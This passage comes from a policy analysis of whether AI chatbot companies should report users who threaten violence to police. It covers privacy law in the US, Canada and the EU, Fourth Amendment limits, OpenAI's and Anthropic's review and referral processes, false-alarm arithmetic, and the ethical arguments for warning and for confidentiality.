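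The rules are odder for a user in Canada. The Act defines a "governmental entity" as a federal, state or local body in the United States, which leaves out the RCMP. A newer exception, whose text FindLaw reproduces, allows disclosure to a foreign government, but only in response to an order, which rules out a tip, and only if that government has a certified agreement with the United States. Read literally, the Act would have let OpenAI give the RCMP Van Rootselaar's name, because its ban on sharing records covers only disclosure to American agencies, but the emergency exception would not have covered the messages.

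A company can get around this by relying on the user's consent, if its terms of service are clear enough to count as consent, or by going to the FBI and letting the FBI tell its foreign counterpart. *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, describes an April 2026 case in which the FBI alerted France's portal for illegal online content to a man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Armed French police arrested him in Strasbourg but found no weapon, and prosecutors later dropped the case. According to the summary, the FBI detected the exchange, so OpenAI's role is unclear.

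The emergency exception doesn't cover fraud or most hacking, because nobody's life is at risk. A provider may disclose contents to protect its own rights or property, which could cover someone who attacks its systems but probably not someone who defrauds pensioners. It may also give police contents that it obtained "inadvertently" and that seem to relate to a crime, but a company that runs software to look for criminals will have difficulty showing that it obtained the contents inadvertently.

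According to PolicyRisk's guide to the section, the Attorney General must tell Congress every year how many accounts the Department of Justice received through emergency disclosures, and summarise the reasons for disclosures in investigations that closed without charges. Those figures don't include tips that go straight to a local police department, as many about schools would.

### Does the Act cover chatbots?

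The Act covers two kinds of business. An electronic communication service, such as an email provider, lets people send and receive messages. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. If a chatbot company is neither, the federal ban on disclosure does not apply, and the company can report the student on any suspicion, however weak, subject to other laws and its own promises.

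The better argument is that the Act applies. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, compares a chat to a visit to a website. In both cases, a person's device sends information to a company's server, and the server sends something back. For more than 20 years, courts have readily treated such exchanges as electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. Search queries have counted as "contents", and she concludes that prompts and a model's replies do too.

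Federal investigators seem to agree. When Homeland Security agents wanted to identify a ChatGPT user in a child-exploitation case in 2025, they applied for a warrant under the Act, although Pfefferkorn admits that the agent who applied may have reused a template for email warrants. Practising lawyers lean the same way. Members of a panel that the law firm Perkins Coie wrote up thought many chatbots probably belong to both categories.

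The opposing argument comes from a murder case. Adrian Pina, accused of killing his brother, sought his brother's private Snapchat, Facebook and Instagram content for his defence. The companies refused, citing the Act. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not cover them, because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. The Act's text gives this some support. Its ban on disclosure by remote computing services covers material only if the provider holds it "solely" to store or process it and may not access the contents for other reasons (text on Justia). AI developers that train new models on their users' chats are plainly accessing the contents for another reason.

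If judges applied that reasoning to chatbots, companies could report users more freely, but the Act would also stop protecting the same conversations from everyone else. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision for that reason, in a joint brief with the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla.

The Act's consent rule further complicates the comparison with websites, because it lets the "intended recipient" of a communication consent to its disclosure. If a prompt is a message to OpenAI's server, OpenAI could claim to be the recipient and consent on its own behalf. A court might well reject that argument, since it would leave users with almost no protection. Until judges settle these points, a careful company will assume that the ban applies, because users can sue over an unlawful disclosure but nobody can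 sue under this Act over a failure to report.

### Canada's emergency exceptions

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), normally requires a company to get a person's consent before disclosing information about them. Section 7(3)(e) makes an exception for an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. This exception is wider than the American one because a threat to "security" need not involve serious injury, and the company can disclose the information to anyone who needs it.

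However, if the person the information concerns is alive, the company must tell them about the disclosure in writing "without delay". A student who learns from an email that the company has reported him might hide a weapon or bring his plans forward before police arrive.

Section 7(3)(d) avoids the problem by letting a company disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative, without sending the user an immediate letter. The company needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of the law that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit. Fraud and hacking can qualify. The student's case is harder, because a wish to hurt people is not an offence and, without a date, it is hard to say he is about to commit one. The company would probably have to rely on the emergency exception and send the letter. PIPEDA would therefore have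 let OpenAI report him to the RCMP in June 2025 if its reviewers had thought the danger was an emergency.

### Europe's data protection rules

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, including sending it to the police. A legal duty is one basis. If the Digital Services Act's duty to report threats to life covers chatbots, that duty makes it lawful to report the student, even though the student gave no date.

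If that duty doesn't cover chatbots, the company can rely on the need to protect someone's "vital interests", meaning in practice their life or physical safety. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial social network could not invoke vital interests in an abstract and preventive way, and that helping the police to prevent crime was not, in principle, a "legitimate interest" of such a business. That case concerned Meta's routine processing of its users' data. A report about one student who has threatened particular people is far more concrete, but a company that forwarded every violent remark just in case would have little legal justification.

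Some sensitive information, including data about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, has extra protection. If the student mentions that he has stopped taking his medication, the vital-interests exception for sensitive data allows the developer to report this only if he is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and most people who can type a threat are not. Unless another law authorises the disclosure, the safest course is to leave the medication out, although a police officer deciding how to approach him would want to know about it.

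Sending data out of Europe requires a further legal ground. An Irish subsidiary can report a French student to the French police without one, but it needs one to send the same file to the FBI. The most obvious grounds are narrow. One repeats the condition about incapacity, and another requires a public interest that EU or national law recognises. A company with European users therefore has good reason to contact European police directly.

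### When a compelled report makes the company a government agent

So far the company has been deciding for itself whether to search for dangerous users and report them. If US legislators required it to do both, the evidence could be harder to use in court.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private parties. A landlord who opens a tenant's suitcase out of curiosity and finds explosives can call the police, and prosecutors can use what the landlord found. But if an officer tells the landlord to open it, courts treat the landlord as the government's agent, and the search normally needs a warrant. Without one, a judge can exclude the explosives from the trial, along with other evidence the police found because of them. A company that scans chats for its own reasons is like the curious landlord, but if a statute compels it to scan, courts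 may treat it as the government's agent. The scans would then normally need a warrant, and no judge could issue one to search everybody's conversations, because a warrant requires probable cause.

The Fourth Amendment protects only what people can reasonably expect to keep private, and chatbot users share their words with a company. As of May 2026, when the Congressional Research Service published *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether users lose that protection for their chatbot histories by sharing them.

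*United States v. Ackerman*, a federal appeals decision from 2016, shows how a report can go wrong. AOL's filter matched one image attached to an email with a known image of child abuse. AOL sent the email, unopened, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four attachments, including three that the filter hadn't flagged. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that the center was a governmental entity or at least the government's agent, and that its analyst had searched further than AOL had. (Prosecutors kept the evidence in the end, because a later ruling found that investigators had acted in good faith.)

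The clearinghouse, not the company, caused the legal problem in *Ackerman*. The practical lesson for an AI developer is to send only what its own reviewers have read. If it attaches a year of chats that nobody at the company has opened, the police may be conducting a new search when they open them.

Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, wants lawmakers to make chatbot companies file reports like the suspicious activity reports that banks file. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, says this could make things worse. In *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, he warns that companies required to do the police's bidding might become de facto government agents. The investigations they now carry out voluntarily could then count as unconstitutional searches.

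Existing law on child-abuse material weakens his objection. Section 2258A requires companies to report such material but expressly does not require them to search for it. Companies like Yahoo have continued to scan for it under this law, and several federal appeals courts have relied on the distinction between reporting and searching. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), the Eighth Circuit held that a reporting requirement alone did not make AOL a government agent when it chose to scan files. A duty to report what a company already knows is therefore much safer constitutionally than a duty to search.

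Reporting is harder to separate from searching when the case involves a threat of violence. Zadig says that to judge a threat, his team looks into where the user lives, what the user has posted elsewhere and whether the user has the means to carry it out. A reporting statute would compel a search if it punished a company for skipping that research or covered threats the company "should have known" about.

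Official pressure can create a Fourth Amendment problem even without an order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed but did not require railways to conduct, because the government had removed legal barriers to the tests and made clear that it wanted them.

Legislators could stay within these limits by requiring a company to report only what it actually knows and letting it decide whether to scan. The company could then escape the duty by scanning less, a risk that a News Arena India article on the duty to warn also raises. Canada faces a similar difficulty. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) argue that mandatory reporting of flagged conversations would mean surveillance on a scale that "sits uneasily" with the country's Charter of Rights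 and Freedoms.

### Privacy policies and contracts that keep no data

A company's own privacy promises can also limit what it reports. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice, so a developer that promises to report only imminent threats may face FTC action for reporting a vaguer one, even if every statute permits the report. This gives lawyers a reason to write policies that allow a broad range of reports.

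Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six US companies in October 2026 and found that only OpenAI had narrowed its referrals to imminent risks to people's physical safety. That finding depends on reading OpenAI's safety notice as overriding its privacy policy, which still allows the company to share data with governments to protect property. Anthropic's terms cover serious harm to people or property and leave the decision to report to the company's "sole discretion". Microsoft says it may report crimes against itself, its employees or its customers. Google and xAI have general disclosure clauses that don't name the police as recipients.

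The student could have read all of these documents without learning whether his messages would lead to a report. None of the six companies says which facts lead to a report or whether it would tell the user afterwards. All five chatbot providers that Christakis (2026) examined in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* promise in some form not to sell users' data, but that promise doesn't cover giving a conversation to the police.

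Some newer products leave the company with nothing to report. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes chats with its AI inside hardware Meta cannot see into. In the second part of the study, Christakis welcomes this as privacy by design instead of by promise, but concedes that a provider that can't see a conversation can't step in to prevent harm.

Businesses that build on a developer's model can often buy a similar zero-retention contract, under which the developer deletes prompts and replies once the model has answered. Automatic filters can still block a request as it arrives, but a reviewer can't check earlier messages to see whether the student has been saying such things for weeks. Where some data does remain, the contract may prevent a report. Confidentiality clauses commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, but a voluntary referral is not one of them, so the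 developer needs a clause that also covers emergencies. The developer also may not know who the student is. If he reached the model through a homework app, the app's maker has his name and perhaps the only copy of what he wrote.

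## Step three: finding dangerous users and judging how real the danger is

Before a company can decide whether to report a user, it has to notice that person among hundreds of millions of others. In December 2024, OpenAI failed to notice Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier from Colorado, when he asked ChatGPT how much Tannerite (a dynamite-like explosive) he could legally buy, what calibre of gun would set it off, and which phones he could activate without giving personal information. Five days later he shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck full of explosive material outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the blast injured seven bystanders. An OpenAI investigator found the messages only after police had identified him, according to the New York Times article in The Star.

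OpenAI then created an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, where an automated system alerts staff to users who seem to be moving towards something dangerous. In June 2025 that system flagged Van Rootselaar's account. This time OpenAI had noticed the user, and its reviewers had to work out what her messages meant.

### From an automated flag to a referral

The most detailed public description of the process is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, two months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Software does the first sorting. It includes classifiers, which are models trained to put text into categories such as "threat" or "harmless", and reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

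When the software flags a conversation, trained staff review the exchange around the flagged message and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a closer look. Banned users can appeal.

OpenAI investigates further only in a small number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators rate the overall risk using "structured criteria", which the company has not published, and consult mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

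One referral went through all of these stages in spring 2026. A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida had been telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and his messages gradually turned into a plan. He wrote that by the end of the month he would wait for his former girlfriend in her gym's car park with flowers and a gun, and that if she refused to take him back, he would kill her and then himself. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company reported him to the FBI, according to 凤凰网's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese press account that draws on the arrest warrant. The FBI passed the messages to the local sheriff's office, where detectives compared them with texts he had sent the woman, judged the threat credible and arrested him on 29 May.

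### What other developers disclose

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published less about how it handles threats. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team of specialists in policy, enforcement, data science and threat intelligence who look for misuse. Police investigators gave a clearer account of what happens to a threat in the case of the Florida woman who allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. They wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. Her statements were severe enough to go to a human review team, which reported them. Constantin adds that the woman wrote the day after the threat that she had a new gun, so the reviewers knew of a target and apparently a weapon.

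Anthropic's privacy policy does not require a harm to be imminent before the company approaches the police. But when a government asks for a user's data without a subpoena or warrant, Anthropic says it provides the data only in an emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death. The stricter rule makes sense for requests because officials may exaggerate an emergency to avoid going to a judge.

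Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear to have published anything comparable to OpenAI's account of its review stages. Google's guidelines for its Gemini chatbot cover what the model may write about violence, such as calls to attack or kill people. For the separate chatbot on its help pages, Google disconnects conversations from the user's account before human reviewers read them, according to its *Chat AI Privacy Hub*. That protects users, but a reviewer who found a threat would not know who wrote it.

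In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, Facebook, now Meta, once told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it would give police information if it believed someone's life was in danger. That promise concerned a social network, where other users can see and report a threat, whereas in a private chat with an AI, usually only the company can. Microsoft's terms do not explain how it would judge a threat to a school.

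### How many users companies refer

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but gave almost no detail when it disclosed the figure on 30 October. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with any earlier quarter. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell how much difference its looser criteria have made.

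There seems to be no public total of referrals for 2025. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told The New York Times that in his time the team contacted law enforcement mainly about child-exploitation material. In August 2026 the Chinese press, citing USA Today, still described OpenAI's police referrals as rare (for example, 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026)). Two hundred referrals in a quarter is rare by most standards, at one for every six million of OpenAI's about 1.2 billion weekly users.

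Reports about child-abuse material are far more common than violence referrals. OpenAI filed 126,597 of them between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, or roughly 300 for every violence referral if both rates held steady over the year. In the same six months, 12,614 of Anthropic's 15,079 child-safety reports came from hash-matching, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). This helps explain the gap, because software can recognise a known image with very little doubt, but there is no list of known threats to compare an angry message with.

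Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in those six months. About 398,000 users appealed and 42,000 won, or roughly one in nine. That rate doesn't show how often bans for threats of violence are mistaken, because the bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and most banned users never appealed. Anthropic gives no total for its violence referrals.

In an emergency request, a government agency asks the company for a user's data because it believes somebody is in danger. This is easy to confuse with a referral, in which the company contacts the authorities on its own initiative. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026.

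OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months but has not listed the figures it will contain. It plans to release the first one, on July to December 2026, early next year. The most useful figures would be the number of users at each stage of review and what police concluded about the users OpenAI referred to them.

### Why most alarms are false

Future attackers are so rare that even a very accurate test will mostly flag harmless people. Better software can reduce this problem but not remove it. OpenAI says that effective safeguards against violence require "solving novel problems in recognizing risk" (quoted by Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*), but this problem is an old one.

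These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published the real ones. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, and 100 of them will carry out a serious attack and reveal it in their conversations. Suppose also that a classifier flags 99% of those attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 future attackers and about 1.2 million other people, so fewer than one in 12,000 flagged users would be dangerous.

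Human reviewers then read all the flagged conversations. Suppose they keep 90% of the real cases and 0.5% of the false ones. About 89 attackers remain, along with 6,000 people who would never have hurt anyone. Even after two highly accurate stages of review, only roughly one in 68 of the remaining users is a real attacker.

Expressing the same calculation as odds shows how much each stage contributes. Before any review, the odds that a given user is an attacker are 1 to 12 million. The classifier is 990 times as likely to flag an attacker as a harmless user (99% divided by 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 990. Reviewers are 180 times as likely to keep a flag on an attacker as on a harmless user (90% divided by 0.5%), so a flag they keep multiplies the odds by another 180. The odds are then about 1 to 67. To reach even odds, the company would need further evidence that is 67 times as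 likely to turn up for an attacker as for a harmless user.

The answer depends heavily on the guesses. With 1,000 attackers instead of 100, about one in eight of the remaining users would be dangerous, and with only ten attackers it would be one in 674. The error rates may also be too optimistic. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of *users* is much better than one that wrongly flags 0.1% of *messages*. If an innocent person sends 1,000 messages and the errors are independent, the second classifier has a 63% chance of flagging that person at least once.

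Reviewing 1.2 million conversations is feasible. At five minutes each, it would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 people. Five minutes may be enough to recognise that a conversation is a scene from a novel, but not to judge a stranger's state of mind. Spending longer on each case would require more reviewers or fewer flagged conversations.

Marple gives some reason for optimism about the reviewers' accuracy. He argues that a threat is in some ways easier to assess in a chatbot conversation than in a search engine, where a query about bombs gives almost no context. But besides fiction writers and fantasists, he mentions researchers who invent believable threats to see how a chatbot responds. These researchers are especially hard to screen out because they are trying to produce exactly what the reviewers are looking for.

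### What "imminent and credible" leaves out

A user most obviously meets OpenAI's test by naming a target, a weapon and a time. OpenAI has not said that its older criteria strictly required all three, but the change O'Leary announced suggests their absence used to count heavily against a referral.

The table applies a strict version of the test to four cases, using only what is publicly known about the messages.

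| Case | Target | Means | Time | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion, December 2024 | None in the published messages | Explosive and a gun | None in the published messages | Did not notice the user |
| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | None known | Guns | None known | Banned the account |
| Florida analyst, spring 2026 | Former girlfriend | Gun | By the end of the month | Reported him |
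| Florida sheriff's office, September 2026 | Sheriff's office | New gun | None known | Reported her |

Only the analyst clearly meets the test. On the published evidence, the two people who went on to carry out attacks do not. Four cases that reached the news are not enough to establish how well the test works in general, but there are clear reasons it would miss people like these. Some attackers have not chosen a target when they first talk about violence. Others work out the details elsewhere, as Van Rootselaar allegedly did on Discord months after her ban, or ask only practical questions without revealing their purpose.

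The strict test also flags some harmless people. A crime novelist, for example, may describe a victim, a weapon and a date more precisely than a murderer would.

OpenAI's looser criteria let reviewers infer from other signs that an attack may be near. It has not said which signs count. Plausible signs include a user returning to the same fantasy every night, saying goodbye to friends or mentioning having just bought a rifle. These signs need more interpretation than a date does, so reviewers will disagree about them more often. The looser criteria also apply only to users the software has already flagged. Reviewers still would not have read Livelsberger's questions unless the automated threshold was low enough to flag them, so O'Leary's promise to reassess that threshold matters as much as the new referral criteria.

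### What threat assessors look for

Police forces, schools and large employers have specialists who judge whether a person is likely to attack someone. They consider the person's intent, ability to carry out the plan, history of violence and access to weapons. They pay close attention to "leakage", which means revealing a planned attack to someone else, for example by boasting to a friend or hinting at it in a school essay.

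Attackers often leak their intent beforehand. The FBI studied 63 people who carried out active shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013 and reported in 2018 that 56% had done so. In an earlier study of 37 school attacks, the US Secret Service and Department of Education found that in about four out of five cases, at least one other person had known of the attacker's idea or plan. Fewer than one in five attackers had threatened the target directly.

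These studies started with attackers and looked backwards, so they show what share of attackers talk about violence. A company reading a conversation needs to know what share of people who talk about violence become attackers, which the studies don't measure and which is certainly far lower.

Researchers have measured how well formal risk assessments predict violence, mostly among prisoners and psychiatric patients. A 2012 review by Seena Fazel and colleagues in the medical journal *BMJ* combined 73 samples, covering 24,827 people. The typical tool for predicting violence correctly identified 92% of those who later became violent, but also wrongly flagged 64% of those who did not. Of the people rated as dangerous, 41% went on to commit violence, which is less impressive given that nearly a quarter of everyone in the samples offended again.

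In the illustrative example, a tool with those error rates would be only 1.4 times as likely to flag a violent person as a harmless one, so a flag would raise the chance that someone is an attacker only from one in 68 to about one in 48. The comparison is rough, since the tools were not designed for chatbot users or mass shootings. Still, it gives little reason to think that an expert with a checklist could reliably pick out the 89 attackers from the 6,000 other people.

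Facts about the specific case can help much more, but most of them are outside the conversation. In the Florida analyst's case, police visited his former girlfriend, who described him as erratic, jealous and controlling. She had ended the relationship by phone because she was so afraid of his reaction. After she blocked him, he kept contacting her from new numbers, and she had saved many of the messages, as 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI had none of this information, which would have made almost anyone take the threat more seriously.

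The conversation was also unreliable evidence of what weapons he had. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, a Korean news report). The lawyer had an obvious reason to deny it, but police can often check whether someone owns guns, while a company usually cannot.

A chat may itself be a form of leakage, though the research deals mainly with what attackers revealed to friends, relatives and classmates. The woman in the sheriff's office case said she used AI like a "diary". If many people do, they will tell a chatbot things they would never tell a friend, and those statements will be weaker evidence of a plan than the same statements made to a person.

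### When a report does more good than harm

Since a company cannot be sure about any of these users, it has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. One simple rule is to report a user if

p × r × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the user will attack, r is the chance that a report would prevent the attack, H is the harm the attack would do, and C is the harm a report does to a user who was never dangerous. The left side is the expected benefit of a report and the right side is its expected cost. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of an attack that justifies a report:

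p = C / (C + r × H)

Only the ratio of H to C matters, so the company has to decide how many harmless people it is willing to report to prevent one attack, but it does not have to put a value on a life. A ratio of 1,000 means it would accept up to 1,000 wrong reports for each attack it prevented.

The next table compares the cut-offs for several combinations with the pool in which one user in 68 (about 1.5%) is a future attacker.

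| H / C | r | Lowest chance of an attack that justifies a report | Does a one-in-68 chance pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.0% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 2% | 4.8% | No |
| 100 | 10% | 9.1% | No |
| 100,000 | 2% | 0.05% | Yes |

With a ratio of 1,000, reporting everyone in the pool is worthwhile if police would prevent at least 6.7% of the attacks they heard about. Nobody knows the real figure. OpenAI says its referrals are making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but it links to only two news stories as support, one about a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of planning to kill his son and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. An arrest does not show that an attack would otherwise have happened. The Tumbler Ridge case is also a reason for caution, because police had already visited that house several times.

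Referrals can also be justified on average even when many of the individual decisions are bad. Suppose reviewers in the earlier example had used stricter criteria that kept 45% of the real attackers and 0.05% of the harmless users. They would have referred about 45 attackers and 600 others, or one attacker in every 14 referrals. Loosening the criteria to reach the original figures would add another 45 attackers, but also 5,400 harmless people. Only 0.8% of these extra referrals would be attackers, which is below the 1.0% cut-off even though the pool as a whole is above it. A company should therefore apply the rule to each user, or at least to each group of similar cases, rather than to the average of all its referrals.

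Imminence is not part of the rule, but it matters indirectly because a prediction about tomorrow is usually more reliable than one about next year, and because the American emergency exception requires urgency. But a distant attack may be easier to prevent, since police have time to talk to the family or remove a gun. A company that waits until an attack is imminent may therefore raise p while lowering r. This is a good argument for OpenAI's decision to rely less heavily on dates, and perhaps for going further where the law allows.

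The rule is less helpful for very large harms. If a biological attack would do a million times as much harm as a wrong report, and a report has a 10% chance of preventing it, the cut-off falls to one in 100,000. The company would then have to report huge numbers of students who asked an odd question about a toxin. It should be suspicious of that result, because such a tiny probability is hardly more than a guess, and because a flood of reports leaves the police less time for each one, which lowers r for all of them. For rare and catastrophic crimes, gathering more evidence before reporting is usually better than relying on the formula.

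Companies can often be much more certain about fraud and hacking, because the crime may take place in the conversation itself. If a reviewer is 90% sure that a user is defrauding pensioners and a report has a 10% chance of stopping it, the report is worthwhile if the fraud does at least slightly more harm than a wrong report would. A reporting threshold limited to physical danger therefore excludes some of the cases in which a company is least likely to be mistaken.

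### Who should decide whether a threat is credible?

Marple thinks the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible enough to investigate. Sean Zadig of Yahoo thinks trained company staff can do much of this work by researching the user first, as his team does. He and some of his colleagues have backgrounds in law enforcement.

The two men disagree less than this suggests. Zadig also says that a company is "not in the position to determine what's happening behind the keyboard" and has an ethical obligation to act even if the user turns out not to have been serious. Marple cannot want the police to hear about everyone the software flags, which in the illustrative example would be 1.2 million people, nearly all of them harmless. Somebody at the company has to read the conversations first, and the two men mainly disagree about how sure that person should be before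 reporting one to the police.

Anthropic's reports to the San Francisco police give each of them some support. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises police records, obtained by the San Francisco Standard, which show that the company reported threats against its staff and offices at least nine times in 2026. Five of the threats came through Claude or customer support, and in those cases Anthropic gave the police identifying details even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

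One user in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic employee ran a background check, the kind of research Zadig recommends, and found a criminal history involving violence that was not in the chat. The employee considered the threat credible, although the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man later told the Standard that Anthropic had done what it was supposed to do.

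Another user said he would bomb the company's headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic filed its report the next day, and its analyst told police he did not find the threat credible because no attack had occurred. In August a third user claimed to have bought a rifle and to have Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". He later said he had been joking. The employee who spoke to police was not worried for his safety but wanted a record of the incident.

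In these cases, where its own people were the targets, Anthropic did roughly what Marple recommends. It passed on what it had and let the police decide. A company naturally takes such threats personally, and it knows where its offices are and who works there. But if staff will report a doubtful threat against their chief executive, they need a good reason not to report an equally doubtful one against a school.

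Companies and the police should each judge what they are in a position to know. Company reviewers can compare a message with months of earlier ones and recognise a novelist or a researcher testing the system. Police can find out whether the user has a gun, a criminal record or a frightened former partner. To apply the word "credible" in OpenAI's threshold, its staff must assess both the conversation and the user's circumstances, though they have evidence only about the conversation. They would do better to ask whether the conversation reads like a real plan and whether the chance of an attack is high enough to justify a police check. Even a check can harm the person concerned, so the police should be able to start with records they already hold before they visit anyone.

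Marple's other reason for distrusting the companies' judgement is that a developer may hesitate to make a referral that shows its chatbot responding badly to a violent user. OpenAI's files on the Florida analyst contained only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, according to the officer who read them. Rijo reports that the Brazilian farmer's lawyer makes the same complaint about his client's case. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a wish to disclose as little as possible. But an officer who sees only the user's side of a conversation will find it harder to tell whether the user was making a plan, playing a part in a story or following the chatbot's suggestions.

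## Step four: weighing a report against its costs and against other responses

Suppose reviewers think a user's messages may describe a real plan for an attack, and the law neither requires nor forbids a report. They can call the police, ban the user, alert a relative or let the chatbot suggest a helpline. The decision rule compares the harm of an attack with the harm of a wrong report. It does not cover why a company should accept responsibility for preventing the attack, or whether a milder response would work as well.

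### The moral case for a warning

In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer imagined a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can wade in to save the child, which would only muddy the passer-by's clothes. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must save the child, whether or not the law requires it. T. M. Scanlon argued more generally in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when doing so takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Reporting a believable plan to attack a school takes perhaps a few hours of a company's staff time.

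However, Singer's passer-by can see the child, while a reviewer has to guess whether anyone is in danger. The passer-by also bears the burden of the rescue personally, whereas a reviewer's wrong guess harms the user. These differences weaken the duty but don't remove it, just as someone who hears what may be a scream from a neighbour's flat should at least knock on the door. A police officer who checks gun records before visiting anyone is taking a similar first step, but a company can't make sure the police start there.

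A company may also be the only one that knows about a danger. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If nobody else can act, the danger remains when the company stays silent. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police already knew the attacker was troubled, and a friend allegedly knew about the plan, so OpenAI's knowledge was only partly exclusive. A more serious objection is that people tell chatbots such things because they expect privacy. If they learned that companies call the police, they might disclose less, leaving companies with less to report.

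The third argument is that the company supplied the tool. A locksmith who has taught a customer to open a certain kind of lock, and then hears the customer planning a burglary, has more reason to speak up than a stranger who overhears the same plan. A developer whose chatbot has explained how to choose a rifle is in the locksmith's position. The developer can reply that its first duty is to fix the chatbot, and that it contributed nothing if the chatbot refused to help. Both points are fair, but fixing the chatbot doesn't take back advice a user already has, and a warning may then be the only remedy left.

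### The moral case for silence

The best defence of confidentiality comes from medicine. In *A Defense of Unqualified Medical Confidentiality* (2006), the philosopher Kenneth Kipnis argued that doctors should keep even a dangerous patient's secrets. If patients know that doctors will report them, those with something to hide will say nothing, so nobody gets a warning and the doctor loses the chance to change the patient's mind.

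Kipnis's argument can justify staying silent while continuing to help someone, as when a doctor keeps a patient's secret and goes on treating them. It doesn't support banning someone and then staying silent. When OpenAI kept Van Rootselaar's secret and closed her account, it gave up both the warning and whatever chance it had of steering her towards help.

Confidentiality matters for innocent users too. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender quoted in Futurism, pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes and may use AI to sort through evidence. If a chatbot company might pass their queries to the police, they can't safely use the chatbot for their clients.

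Critics also object to private companies acting as police. A reviewer applying unpublished criteria can cause police to send armed officers to someone's home before any judge has looked at the evidence. One reply is that the police still decide what to do, just as they do when a shopkeeper reports a threat. But shopkeepers don't search the private conversations of a billion people. The objection is therefore to the scanning, which companies do to enforce their own rules whether or not they report anyone. Reporting makes the scanning much more dangerous for users, who might otherwise lose only an account, because an appeal can reverse a ban but not a police raid.

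A report can severely harm the person reported even when the police find it useful. In June 2026 Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had written to ChatGPT for nearly two months about killing his eight-year-old son. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which retells a BBC investigation, says the police acted quickly because they believed he meant to kill the boy by 20 June. They held him for 54 days. In September he still faced no charges, but he had to wear an electronic bracelet and could not contact his son.

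The officer in charge said that everything the platform reported had turned out to be true. Police had found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances at the farmer's home. His lawyer says he was just talking nonsense to a chatbot. OpenAI may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a suicidal man in jail when he needed a doctor, and the noose is consistent with both possibilities.

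The Florida analyst whom OpenAI reported over the threat to his former girlfriend pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. By then, according to 박, he had posted $100,000 bail and reportedly lost his job at an investment bank. An innocent user who was arrested could suffer the same losses before being cleared. The police decide whether to make an arrest, and most reports need not lead to one, but a company that knows how police usually respond shares responsibility for what follows.

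### Do people say less when they think someone is watching?

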